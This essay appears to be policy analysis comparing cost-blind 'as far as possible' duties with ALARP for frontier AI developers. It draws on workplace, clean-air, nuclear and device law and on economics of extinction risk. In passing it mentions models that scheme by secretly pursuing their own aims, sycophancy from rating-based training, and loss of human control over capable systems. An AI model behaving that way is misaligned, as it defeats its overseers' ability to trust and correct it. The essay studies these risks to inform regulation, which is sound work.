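Hocutt's mistake helps the case for the cost-blind duty because engineers could check it, whereas no inspection could establish whether saving five lives a year is worth $200 million. Some mills had already reached 200 micrograms when OSHA wrote the rule, so an inspector with a dust meter could show that level was achievable. Similarly, inspectors could try to get pathogen advice past the developer's screening system and count how often they succeed.

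Still, it is often hard to judge what can be done. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found in 1995 that OSHA was poor at judging the potential of leading-edge technology, and that experts in its rulemakings disagreed about whether new safety measures worked. A frontier AI regulator would deal almost entirely with leading-edge technology. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that AFAP leaves it to technical standards bodies, whose members mostly come from the industry, to decide when a company has done enough. Inspectors can measure how well a screening system blocks known tricks, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a much more capable model would stay under human control. The argument is therefore weakest for loss of control, the danger that worries many of these writers most.

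### Clean air and commercial pressure

The Clean Air Act goes further than the workplace law in excluding cost. Since 1970 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When the EPA tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997, trucking firms, other companies and three states sued. They argued that very strict standards might close whole industries, and that the resulting poverty would damage people's health.

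In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), Justice Scalia, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, called that point "unquestionably true" but held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air quality standards. He reasoned that other sections of the Clean Air Act mention cost expressly, and that Congress would not have given the agency so important a power through vague words like "requisite". No justice disagreed with the result.

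Justice Breyer, who reached the same result partly by a different route, explained why a legislature might want a rule that ignores cost. The law's sponsors meant to force companies to invent. Senator Edmund Muskie told colleagues that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". An opponent warned that a 90 per cent cut in exhaust pollutants could destroy the car industry. The catalytic converter then made large reductions possible without economic disaster. Breyer added that regulators who try to estimate the cost of future technologies invite long and possibly unresolvable arguments. AI developers could reasonably say the same about safeguards not yet invented.

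However, the Act does not require perfectly clean air. "Requisite" means neither lower nor higher than necessary, and Breyer noted that the EPA may accept small risks and may consider whether a rule would harm more people than it protects. States may consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut emissions, and the EPA can extend deadlines. In effect, Congress excluded cost from the decision about how clean the air should be but allowed it in decisions about how and when to meet that standard. An AI law on this model would let a developer choose the cheapest safeguards that met the standard, but not argue for a weaker standard because safeguards were expensive.

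A rule like this also makes it clear to managers that commercial pressure is no defence. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, its openly stated motive was to avoid losing out to OpenAI. Although they oppose AFAP, they concede that it has "symbolic force" and might discourage companies from settling every doubt in favour of saving money. A safety team should find it easier to win an argument for a $200 million screening system if it can tell its managers that cost is legally irrelevant.

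Managers will consider cost anyway, and may hide that they did. After the European Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce the risks of medical devices "as far as possible" (AFAP), some consultants advised them to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this kind of pretence conflicts with trustworthy AI. The companies in *Whitman* similarly alleged that the EPA was secretly considering cost. Scalia replied that proof of this would be a reason to strike down the air standards, but not to change the law. That is a good legal answer, and a hidden cost analysis could be damaging evidence against a developer. But somebody has to find it first, so a duty that ignores cost would work best alongside a duty to show regulators how the company made its safety decisions.

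### Does "possible" include not releasing the model?

The surest way to stop people misusing a model is not to build it. A developer always has that option, and under a duty that ignores cost, it cannot cite lost revenue as a reason to build the model anyway. What the duty requires therefore depends on whether not building a model counts as a way of reducing risk.

If it does count, the duty amounts to a ban on release. Even with screening, the model in the example has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic, and the developer could remove that risk by abandoning the model. No amount of care would make a release lawful, so a careful developer would be in the same position as a reckless one. Some people who regard any risk of extinction as unacceptable might welcome such a ban.

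Senator Peter Dominick raised the problem in 1970 about a sentence in the Senate's draft workplace safety law. He warned that, taken literally, the sentence could "close every business in this nation", because the best way to eliminate a danger might be "the prohibition of the occupation itself". An official would have to forbid all risky work or ignore Congress. Dominick failed to get the sentence deleted, but he and two other senators rewrote it. The new version emphasised feasibility as a limit and applied only to material harm from toxic materials and harmful physical agents. Given that history and Scalia's refusal to find large powers in vague words, an American court would probably want clearer language than "as far as possible" before it banned an industry.

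On the narrower reading, the duty assumes that the developer will release the model and requires the developer to make it as safe as it can. EU law suggests this reading. A device manufacturer must not worsen the benefit-risk ratio, and a device that nobody sells has no benefits. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems also concerns reducing risk through design and development. On this reading, the developer would have to build the screening but could then release the model with the 1 in 20,000 risk.

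But if the best screening anyone can build would stop only one attack in a hundred, the developer could install it, leave the risk at almost 1 in 10,000, and still comply. The less anyone knows about making a model safe, the less this version of the duty requires. Device law avoids that result only because it has a separate test of whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A frontier AI law that borrowed the phrase without the test would require safeguards regardless of cost, but would still permit a model that no safeguard could make safe.

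Many precautions also fall between a safeguard and abstention. The developer could remove pathogen research from the training data, offer the model's biology skills only to vetted laboratories, or wait a year for better screening. Each withholds part of the product. A legislature that wanted the narrower reading would have to decide how much usefulness the duty can require a developer to give up.

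The Senate committee behind the Clean Air Act chose a clearer rule, that existing polluters "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down". Similarly, Germany does not license a nuclear operator who cannot take the required precautions. Under rules like these, a company has to stop when it misses a defined standard, but not merely because some risk exists.

### If nobody knows how to make the model safe

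The choice of reading matters most to people who think adequate safeguards do not yet exist. Bengio writes that nobody knows how to make an AI system behave morally, or even as its developers intend, once it matches or exceeds human abilities. Collman and colleagues do not expect engineers at AI companies to find adequate protection against a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans whose goals conflict with human goals. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding.

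The narrow version of AFAP would let a developer go ahead with a project as long as the developer first installed every available safeguard. Collman and colleagues say developers should instead estimate the total risk of their approach, including dangers they have not thought of, and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. This test takes account of cost, because it weighs risk against benefit, but unlike the narrow version of AFAP, it can stop a project.

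Miotti (2025) writes more bluntly in *Taking control* that "the safeguards do not exist." Miotti, who works at the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, objects that company safety policies let development continue until a test shows that a model is dangerous. Miotti would reverse the burden of proof. Before building a system that used more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer would need affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction was below an acceptable level. The developer might have to show that the system could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Above a higher computing limit, only a single international institution could develop AI.

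Miotti admits that experts do not know how to produce affirmative evidence of safety. Developers could not proceed without that evidence, so applying the rule today would stop development above the lower limit. Unlike AFAP, however, the rule accepts some risk, and a developer that proved its risk was low enough would not have to reduce it further.

Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, which is a reason to set the acceptable level of risk very low. Someone who wants to dismiss a risk of extinction needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants to take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would be much worse than wrongly heeding it. As a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

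It is unclear what would count as a "flight" for AI. If it means a year of operation, a model with a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of causing extinction would be at 500 times Price's bound, even if its developer had done everything possible to make it safe. Price asks which risks deserve attention and does not discuss how much a company must spend on reducing them. The principle also implies that some risks are improbable enough to ignore, whereas a literal AFAP duty would still require safeguards against them.

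The people most pessimistic about the technology therefore have little reason to ask for AFAP in its narrow form. They need a limit on the remaining risk, or a burden of proof that a developer must meet before it builds anything. AFAP better suits someone who thinks effective safeguards exist, or soon will, and fears companies will refuse to pay for them.

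## The case for a duty that weighs cost against risk

The main argument for a duty that weighs cost against risk is that every developer, however careful, has to stop adding safeguards somewhere, and the law should make it explain why it stopped there. People can accept this without thinking that a developer's money matters as much as strangers' lives. Fraser and Bello y Villarino made this argument in 2023 against the European Commission's draft AI Act, which would have required providers of high-risk AI to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP). They had in mind uses such as hiring software, rather than AI that could cause mass death, but most of their reasoning applies to both.

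### The tenth screening system

After building its screening system, the developer in the example could add a second, independent one that halves the remaining risk, then a third that does the same, and so on. Each costs $200 million a year. The first saves five lives a year on average, and the second saves two and a half. The tenth would save about one life a century, at a cost of roughly $20 billion. A literal AFAP duty would still require the tenth system, and an eleventh, because each would improve safety.

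Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect a company with a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP) to stop where industry standards do, or at a point it chooses by privately weighing the cost. Either way, the company does not have to give a reason that outsiders can dispute. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have the trade-off between cost and risk made openly, on stated principles.

Those principles come from the law of negligence. Courts in common law countries consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs, and how far the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Speed limits illustrate the last factor. A limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths but destroy most of the value of having cars. French and German legal writers discuss the same factors, although courts there rely on them less. Judges rarely quantify these factors.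 They mostly look for obvious disproportion, where the company has done far too little or the claimant is asking for far too much.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino take account of the company's expenses partly because the public is likely to pay them in the end. They also point out that the AI systems with the most social value may be the riskiest, because people use them where the stakes are high. They would let a company ignore trivial risks, since each further reduction of a small risk achieves less.

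The example of the tenth screen is a good argument against AFAP in its strictest form. It is weaker against current EU device law, which lets a manufacturer stop when another control would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Ten screens would presumably worsen it by slowing every answer and blocking many harmless questions. But that limit does not excuse a developer from adding a safeguard that is merely expensive. The example is also of little use in judging the first screen, which a developer and a regulator are more likely to disagree about.

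### Does ALARP lean far enough towards safety?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that weighing cost and risk equally could undermine public trust in AI. They therefore want the law to give risk more weight than cost and to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. They think ALARP's test of gross disproportion already does this. They proposed ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's AFAP and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible", the phrase legislators eventually enacted. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* goes further and argues that ALARP can help lawyers interpret the Act's notion of acceptable residual risk.

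ALARP limits how many screens the developer must build. The second screen would cost eight times the value of the lives it saved, and the third would cost sixteen times. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer must build the first two screens but not the third.

ALARP is also supposed to give safety more weight as the risk grows. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, which has a "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave outcomes. According to HSE, the extra weight partly makes up for imprecision in estimates, which tends to be greatest for rare and severe events. HSE also believes companies should take into account that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, though no court has ruled on the point.

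The rule that doubt should be resolved towards precaution may matter more than the multiple. A developer who followed it would put the chance of an epidemic at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, which would justify the first screen without any argument about gross disproportion. But the rule does not specify how pessimistic to be. Someone can always suggest a higher figure, and with a high enough one the developer would have to build the third screen, the fourth and eventually the tenth. Somebody therefore has to decide which estimates to take seriously, because otherwise ALARP could require almost as much as AFAP.

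Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that ALARP need not be lenient. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, which also cover a related environmental duty, came out of talks between ministries, nuclear companies and their regulators. The participants were concerned that people were applying ALARP too heavily, and they wanted more proportionate decisions, with less cost and delay. However, the nuclear industry has a specialist regulator with decades of practice, and frontier AI has nothing similar.

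A survey of experts suggests how much risk might remain if developers did only what was economical. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. The experts still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 5 per cent or more for each kind, and at 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. These are opinions about a loosely described scenario, but if they are even roughly right, an ordinary cost-benefit test would be a poor rule for frontier AI. ALARP would require more than that test, because the more risk remains, the harder it is to show that the cost of another safeguard is grossly disproportionate.

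### When the possible loss is infinite

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply ALARP directly to frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They write about safety cases, which dangerous industries have used for decades, and object that AI researchers have mostly based theirs on how a finished model behaves in tests. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because its test flights succeeded. They want AI developers to document their decisions throughout a model's life, from choosing its training data to retiring it.

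Extinction is a problem for any such document. Safety engineers calculate risk from probability and severity, and if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, "the severity quantum would appear to be infinite". Feakins and colleagues write that ALARP eases this problem. The person responsible for the risk can deploy the model if they judge that reducing the risk further would take effort grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

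But an infinite loss is still a problem under ALARP. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss. If the developer halves the probability, the expected loss is still infinite, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no figure to compare with $200 million. If the developer instead multiplies the reduction in probability by the loss, every safeguard has an infinite benefit, no finite cost is disproportionate to it, and the developer must build the tenth screen after all. Lord Justice Asquith's wording leads to the same result, because he excused a mine owner only where the risk was "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

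To avoid this, the developer has to treat the loss as finite or treat some probabilities as too small to count. HSE does something like the latter when it tells companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. But it adds that whether to consider an unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on the consequences, so this limit may exclude very little when the consequence is extinction. Someone has to make one of these two judgements before ALARP can be applied, and ALARP offers no method for making either.

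ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") offers developers a more manageable question. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, reduces the test to what more the company could do and why it shouldn't do it. A developer can at least reach a decision on that question without putting a price on humanity, by trying to show that the remaining options would barely change the probability of disaster.

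The decision to deploy could still be a bad one. If no known safeguard did much to keep a very capable system under control, every further measure would look futile, and the developer could satisfy ALARP while running a large risk of extinction. ONR warns inspectors that a risk can be unacceptable even after a company has met its ALARP duty. Feakins and colleagues write that developers "might choose to deploy a system regardless". ALARP does permit this, but that does not show that deployment would be acceptable.

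### Engineers can only work on one safeguard at a time

Another argument for weighing cost is that safeguards draw on the same limited resources. Suppose the engineers who would build the third screen could instead protect the model's weights, the files a thief could use to run the model without any screening. If protecting the weights would prevent more deaths, a duty that simply requires both safeguards gives the developer no reason to protect the weights first.

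The timing of safety work could also affect the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a developer might divide its computing power between safety and other uses. In the model, concentrating one kind of safety spending early, rather than keeping it constant, lowers the probability of catastrophe by between 0.5 and 8.5 percentage points, depending on the assumptions. This is a reason to think about timing, but the size of the effect is little more than a guess because the assumptions are bold. The main version starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the top of the range considered, and bases the productivity of safety research on the assumption that a year's pause would cut that chance to 40 per cent.

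The argument is much stronger when the scarce resource is people rather than money. A developer with billions of dollars can pay for both safeguards, and a cost-blind duty would make it do so out of profits. Under ALARP, too, neither ONR nor HSE considers whether a company can afford a measure. Skilled engineers are harder to find at short notice. ONR accepts that problems of prioritisation can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" a measure involves. A sensible court would probably read AFAP in the same way, because the same engineers cannot do two jobs at once. That reading would excuse a delay in building the weaker safeguard, but not a refusal ever to build it.

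### Rivals, side effects and lost cures

Safeguards can also do harm. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to help with weapons but can also make it more sycophantic. HSE deals with a similar problem on building sites, where scaffold fans, the sloping platforms that catch falling objects, protect the public but endanger the workers who put them up. HSE expects the company to control both dangers, and to leave the fans out only if they would still create more danger than they prevent. AFAP also allows for new dangers, so this is more a reason to design safeguards carefully than to prefer ALARP.

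A more contentious claim is that strict duties help careless competitors. If the developer in the example spends two months on screening, a rival with weaker safeguards might take its customers and lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses the "alignment tax", the computing power and time that safety work takes away from development. It argues that American and Chinese developers are rationally keeping this tax low to move faster, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence. This argument can support either side. A country that ignored the cost of delay might let foreign developers take the lead. But if developers already cut safety work to save time, a law that lets them count delay as a cost would give them another way to justify those cuts.

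Under ALARP as ONR applies it, a developer could not count the danger from a rival's model. A company may count profits lost through delay, but not risks or sacrifices outside its own undertaking. ONR can consider effects on other companies when it decides how to enforce the law, but it regards national questions such as energy supply as beyond its authority. The race between developers is therefore mainly a matter for legislators, who can decide which companies the duty covers and seek agreements with other countries.

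The argument from lost benefits has the most moral force because those benefits can include saved lives. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at HSE, point out that existing practice also carries risks, and that too much pessimism about complex models can keep useful technology out of industry. Their example is an image-recognition model that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. In a test on 246 images, it missed 2 of 64 cracks and 7 of 45 cases of porosity (small gas pockets in the metal). They compared a human inspector at £350 an image with the model alone, and with a hybrid in which the inspector checked any weld where the model reported one of the more serious defects. Even on the unrealistic assumption that the inspector never made a mistake, the hybrid was the better choice if the only defects were cracks and more than 87 per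 cent of the welds were sound.

The study shows that a company can compare an AI system with what people do now and find some use of it worthwhile despite its errors. But its method selects the option with the lowest expected cost, without the extra weight for safety that gross disproportion requires. The method also relies on errors that have been counted and losses that are limited, as the two kinds of weld failure in the model typically cost about £50,000 and £240,000.

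Any figures for frontier AI would have to be invented. Suppose a developer's model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year. If screening delayed the model's release by two months, about 170 people would die who could have been saved. Suppose also that screening would take more than thirty years to save as many. On those figures, building the screening before release would be a mistake, and requiring it would cause deaths. But the figures could easily be wrong. Researchers might find the treatment just as quickly with another model, or the developer might be able to release the model to hospitals first. The estimate of lives saved would also come from the developer, which earns money from selling the model.

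Fraser and Bello y Villarino would count the lost treatment, because their four factors include a precaution's effect on the usefulness of an activity. Under ONR's reading of ALARP, it apparently would not count, because patients' losses fall outside the developer's undertaking. They recommend ALARP as a convenient way to apply their principles, but it may leave out the benefits that give those principles much of their appeal. A legislature that wanted developers to consider lost treatments would have to write that into the law.

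### What the developer would have to show

In several high-hazard industries, a company must show a regulator that it has reduced risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator, expects operators to show through reasoned and supported arguments that they could not reasonably adopt any other practicable option. The guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is detailed enough to work out what ALARP would mean for a frontier AI developer, although HSE is reviewing its guidelines, which date from 2001.

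The developer would first list its options, from safest to least safe. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. For the biology model, the developer might first consider removing pathogen research from the training data, then offering the biology skills only to vetted laboratories, and then screening. The list should include partial measures, such as blocking questions about a few especially dangerous pathogens while engineers build the full system. HSE accepts that it could not reject a design that was essential to a business, so a regulator probably could not insist that the developer release nothing. But HSE expects such cases to be rare, and a company that sells a general assistant would struggle to prove that expertise in pathogens is essential to its business.

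The developer would then compare these options with good practice elsewhere. In an established industry, a company that follows recognised good practice has usually done enough. ONR asks for good practice rather than best practice, but for a new kind of risk it treats good practice as only a starting point. HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good. Stelling and colleagues gave company frameworks low scores, which suggests that a frontier developer would find little worth copying. Under one framework they quote, the company considers a catastrophic outcome only if it can define a scenario leading to that outcome that someone could simulate. This leaves out any danger the company has not imagined.

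The developer would next estimate how far each option would reduce the risk. HSE measures the reduction from the present situation or, for something not yet built, from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. Feakins and colleagues mention a possible model for such estimates. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reported that a training method had cut "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. These figures describe behaviour in tests, and there is no agreed way to convert them into the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that an ALARP demonstration needs. ONR wants companies to check how their conclusions change when uncertain figures change, so the developer would have to repeat its comparison with, say, a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic.

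A developer may count equipment, training and lost profit as costs of a safeguard, but only the extra amount that the safeguard causes. If a launch is delayed by two months but would have slipped by one month anyway, the developer may count only one month of the delay. Some safeguards also make a model less capable, a loss that AI researchers call a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are simple to implement and reduce capability very little. The method it proposes adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data to improve its behaviour, and appears to affect general capabilities only marginally. Under ALARP, a developer would find it hard to justify refusing a safeguard like that if it worked.

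The developer must then justify every refusal. ONR does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument, or let a company use one to defend an intolerable risk. These limits partly answer Ziosi and colleagues, who consider such calculations poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. If several options pass the test, HSE expects the company to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is nearly as safe and much cheaper.

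Even after release, the developer would have to reassess the screening if users found a way around it, or if cheaper computing meant that the third screen no longer cost sixteen times its benefit.

Most companies now do much less than this. Ziosi and colleagues observe that company frameworks tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, which makes the safeguards harder to justify because they are no longer directly linked to particular ways people might be harmed.

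### Who does the weighing, and who checks it

The developer would do most of this weighing itself, and it would save money by concluding that the risk was too low to justify a precaution. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection, and they accept that commercial providers have an interest in settling doubts in favour of lower costs. They reply that the law should require companies to settle doubts in favour of precaution. That may work for doubts a company admits to having, but it does less about managers who have sincerely persuaded themselves that the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 100,000, as NASA's managers seem to have done about the space shuttle.

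They also ask what right a company's engineers have to decide how much risk other people should bear. The European Commission has called this "an eminently political responsibility". Even judges find such decisions hard, and some critics think the "reasonable person" of negligence law merely disguises a judge's own preferences. Technical standards bodies are no better placed to decide, since they have little experience of human rights.

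Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want a regulator with political legitimacy, such as the EU's AI Office, to issue guidance on acceptable risk, and want affected people to have a say in it. They cite research suggesting that civil society groups seldom influence standards because they lack money, often do not qualify to take part, and do not always understand the process. Public funding and a central support organisation could help.

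This plan is reasonable for hiring software, where trade unions or disability groups can speak for job applicants, but it is harder to apply to a model that might start an epidemic, since those affected include everyone alive, most of them outside the EU. Feakins and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but later give the decision to the "risk owner", who for a frontier model would presumably be the developer. An elected government could at least set the terms on which the developer decides.

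Outsiders must also be able to see why a company refused a safeguard. If the reasons stay in the company's files, they may come out only in court, after people have died. Some ALARP regimes avoid this by requiring approval in advance. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* requires applicants to satisfy the regulator, with a compelling argument and evidence, that they have taken all reasonable measures, including considering further ways to reduce risk. Spaceflight is a useful precedent because, like frontier AI, it is a new industry in Britain.

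A frontier AI regulator with the same powers could demand the list of options and read the reasons for each refusal. It could check the $200 million against the price of computing and the salaries of reviewers. It would have far more trouble checking the 1 in 10,000 estimate. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified, so it may create a false sense of safety. The regulator could still reject an estimate that the developer failed to support, because under ALARP the developer has to prove its case.

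## Whether costs can be weighed against extinction

To apply ALARP, a regulator has to compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. A developer may refuse a safeguard only if

**cost ÷ (reduction in probability × value of the harm) > disproportion factor**

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives inspectors this rule in slightly different words. In the screening example, the cost was $200 million a year and the benefit $50 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit was 4. That calculation used a limited number of deaths. When the harm is extinction, people can dispute every term in the formula except perhaps the cost.

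### Where the factors come from

HSE traces its factors to evidence it gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its nuclear inspectors took those figures as a starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous installations adopted similar rules of thumb, but HSE judges each case separately.

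The factor used in practice for major accidents seems to have settled near the top of the range. The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor. UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, similarly advises that a factor below 10 needs robust justification.

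These factors are awkward to apply to a frontier model. Without screening, the epidemic in the earlier example would kill ten people a year on average out of 8.2 billion, so each person's annual risk is about 1 in 800 million. That individual risk is very low, which suggests a factor of 2, and the developer could then refuse the screening. But the epidemic would kill far more people in a single event than a chemical explosion, which suggests a factor of 10, and the developer would then have to build the screening. HSE tells companies to consider both individual risk and the severity of an accident, but gives no rule for combining them. Severity should surely count for more here, because otherwise the same danger would seem smaller when spread across more people.

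### Three invented safeguards

The formula also needs a value for the harm. The usual starting point is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers either ask people or observe their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

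If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 8.2 billion people are worth $82 quadrillion. Suppose a developer is considering three safeguards against extinction. All the costs and probabilities below are invented.

| Safeguard | Cost | Cut in probability of extinction | Value of the cut | Cost ÷ value | Cost ÷ value if the cut is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 billion | 1 in a million | $82 billion | 0.02 | 0.2 |
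| B | $20 billion | 1 in 10 million | $8.2 billion | 2.4 | 24 |
| C | $500 million | 1 in a billion | $82 million | 6.1 | 61 |

With a factor of 1, which is an ordinary cost-benefit test, the developer must build only A. With a factor of 3 it must build A and B, and with a factor of 10 it must build all three. On these figures, a cost-blind duty requires the same measures as ALARP at a factor of 10.

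If every probability in the table is ten times too high, the developer must still build A but may refuse B and C, even with a factor of 10. If the probabilities are ten times too low, it must build all three, even with a factor of 1. A revised estimate could therefore make a dispute between the regulator and the developer about the right factor irrelevant.

The result for A is much less sensitive to errors in the estimate. The developer could refuse A only if the estimated reduction were about forty times too high with a factor of 1, or about four hundred times too high with a factor of 10. Both duties therefore require a strong safeguard at a moderate price, even if the developer can estimate its effect only roughly.

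B and C depend on numbers that nobody can check. No experiment could show whether B lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, since it has never happened and could happen only once.

HSE's checklist, written with industrial accidents in mind, allows for inputs that may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that factor, the company does not have a compelling case for refusal, unless it has already used the most cautious figure. If the estimates for C are uncertain by a factor of ten and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer would need a ratio above 100 to refuse C, and even the lower estimate in the table gives only 61. If the uncertainty were a hundredfold, the ratio would have to exceed 1,000.

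Applied literally, ALARP therefore comes closer to a duty that ignores cost the less anyone knows about the risk. But a regulator would probably not insist on a safeguard that cost 900 times its estimated benefit.

### What economists think the risk is worth

Economists have used similar reasoning to ask how much a whole society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million. At that value, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying, which is more than annual US output per person. He also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3 per cent.

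In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for some years, after which extinction either happens or does not. His main case assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the reducible part. On those assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

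Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs. These figures do not include any value for future generations. Gilson (2026) puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

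In a third of the runs, however, the best level of spending was zero. This happened when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. If Jones's main case had started with a 0.1 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent, the best level would also have been zero. Jones's answer is therefore as sensitive to a tenfold error as the verdicts on B and C.

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input. Jones tried values from useless to almost completely effective, because there were no data to narrow the range. Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety could halve the danger in 2.9 months, but that figure comes from fitting a model to forecasters' judgements.

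*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If it had reason to leave people alone, the risk would be lower and less spending to reduce it would be justified.

Jones's result is also a budget for society, which a government could fund through taxes. It does not show which safeguards a regulator should demand from one company. But it undermines the idea that weighing costs against benefits must lead to modest precautions, because most of his runs justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year even without a disproportion factor.

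### When the calculation favours not building

Jones assumes that someone will develop the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether anyone should. They compare two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. In the other, AI takes over the running of the economy. If its goals match human interests, growth might rise to 30 per cent a year, and if they do not, everyone dies at once. A planner acting for humanity should take the gamble only if

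**probability of extinction < 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with safe AI)**

The answer depends mainly on how much people gain from becoming extremely rich. Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume a "risk aversion" of 2, which puts a ceiling on how good life can get, however much people consume. Well-off people are already close to that ceiling, so faster growth adds little, and the planner should build the AI only if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. If every doubling of consumption is instead worth as much as the one before, the planner should accept a chance of up to 45 per cent, about 40,000 times as high. Both figures discount the future by 3 per cent a year.

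The strict limit also depends on how far above bare subsistence people are assumed to live. In the model, life has no value at subsistence, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. If they consumed 50 times the subsistence amount, the same equations would give a limit of about 1 in 100. The 1 in 100,000 figure should therefore not go into a law, although even a 1 in 100 limit would rule out development if the risk is as high as many AI researchers and company leaders estimate.

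Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay for safety. Even on the assumption more favourable to AI, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The economy in this estimate grows at 30 per cent a year, so after about seven years people would be consuming as much as they do today, even while giving up that share.

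These results do not show that ALARP would stop a dangerous project. Growiec and Prettner weigh the technology's total benefits against its total risk, whereas neither ALARP nor the narrow version of AFAP limits the risk that remains after safeguards. So a law that balanced a model's benefits against its total risk could be stricter than a duty that ignored the cost of safeguards.

### Is $82 quadrillion a meaningful number?

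One objection to the example is that nobody could pay $82 quadrillion, so it seems odd to call it the value of anything. The figure is more than 2,600 times the annual output of the United States and far exceeds the world's total wealth.

But the formula doesn't require anyone to pay $82 quadrillion, which is only a step in the arithmetic. Safeguard A reduces each person's chance of dying by 1 in a million, which is worth $10 to each of them at the standard rate. B is worth $1 to each person, and C is worth one cent. These are small sums for small reductions in risk, which is what the value of a statistical life is meant to measure.

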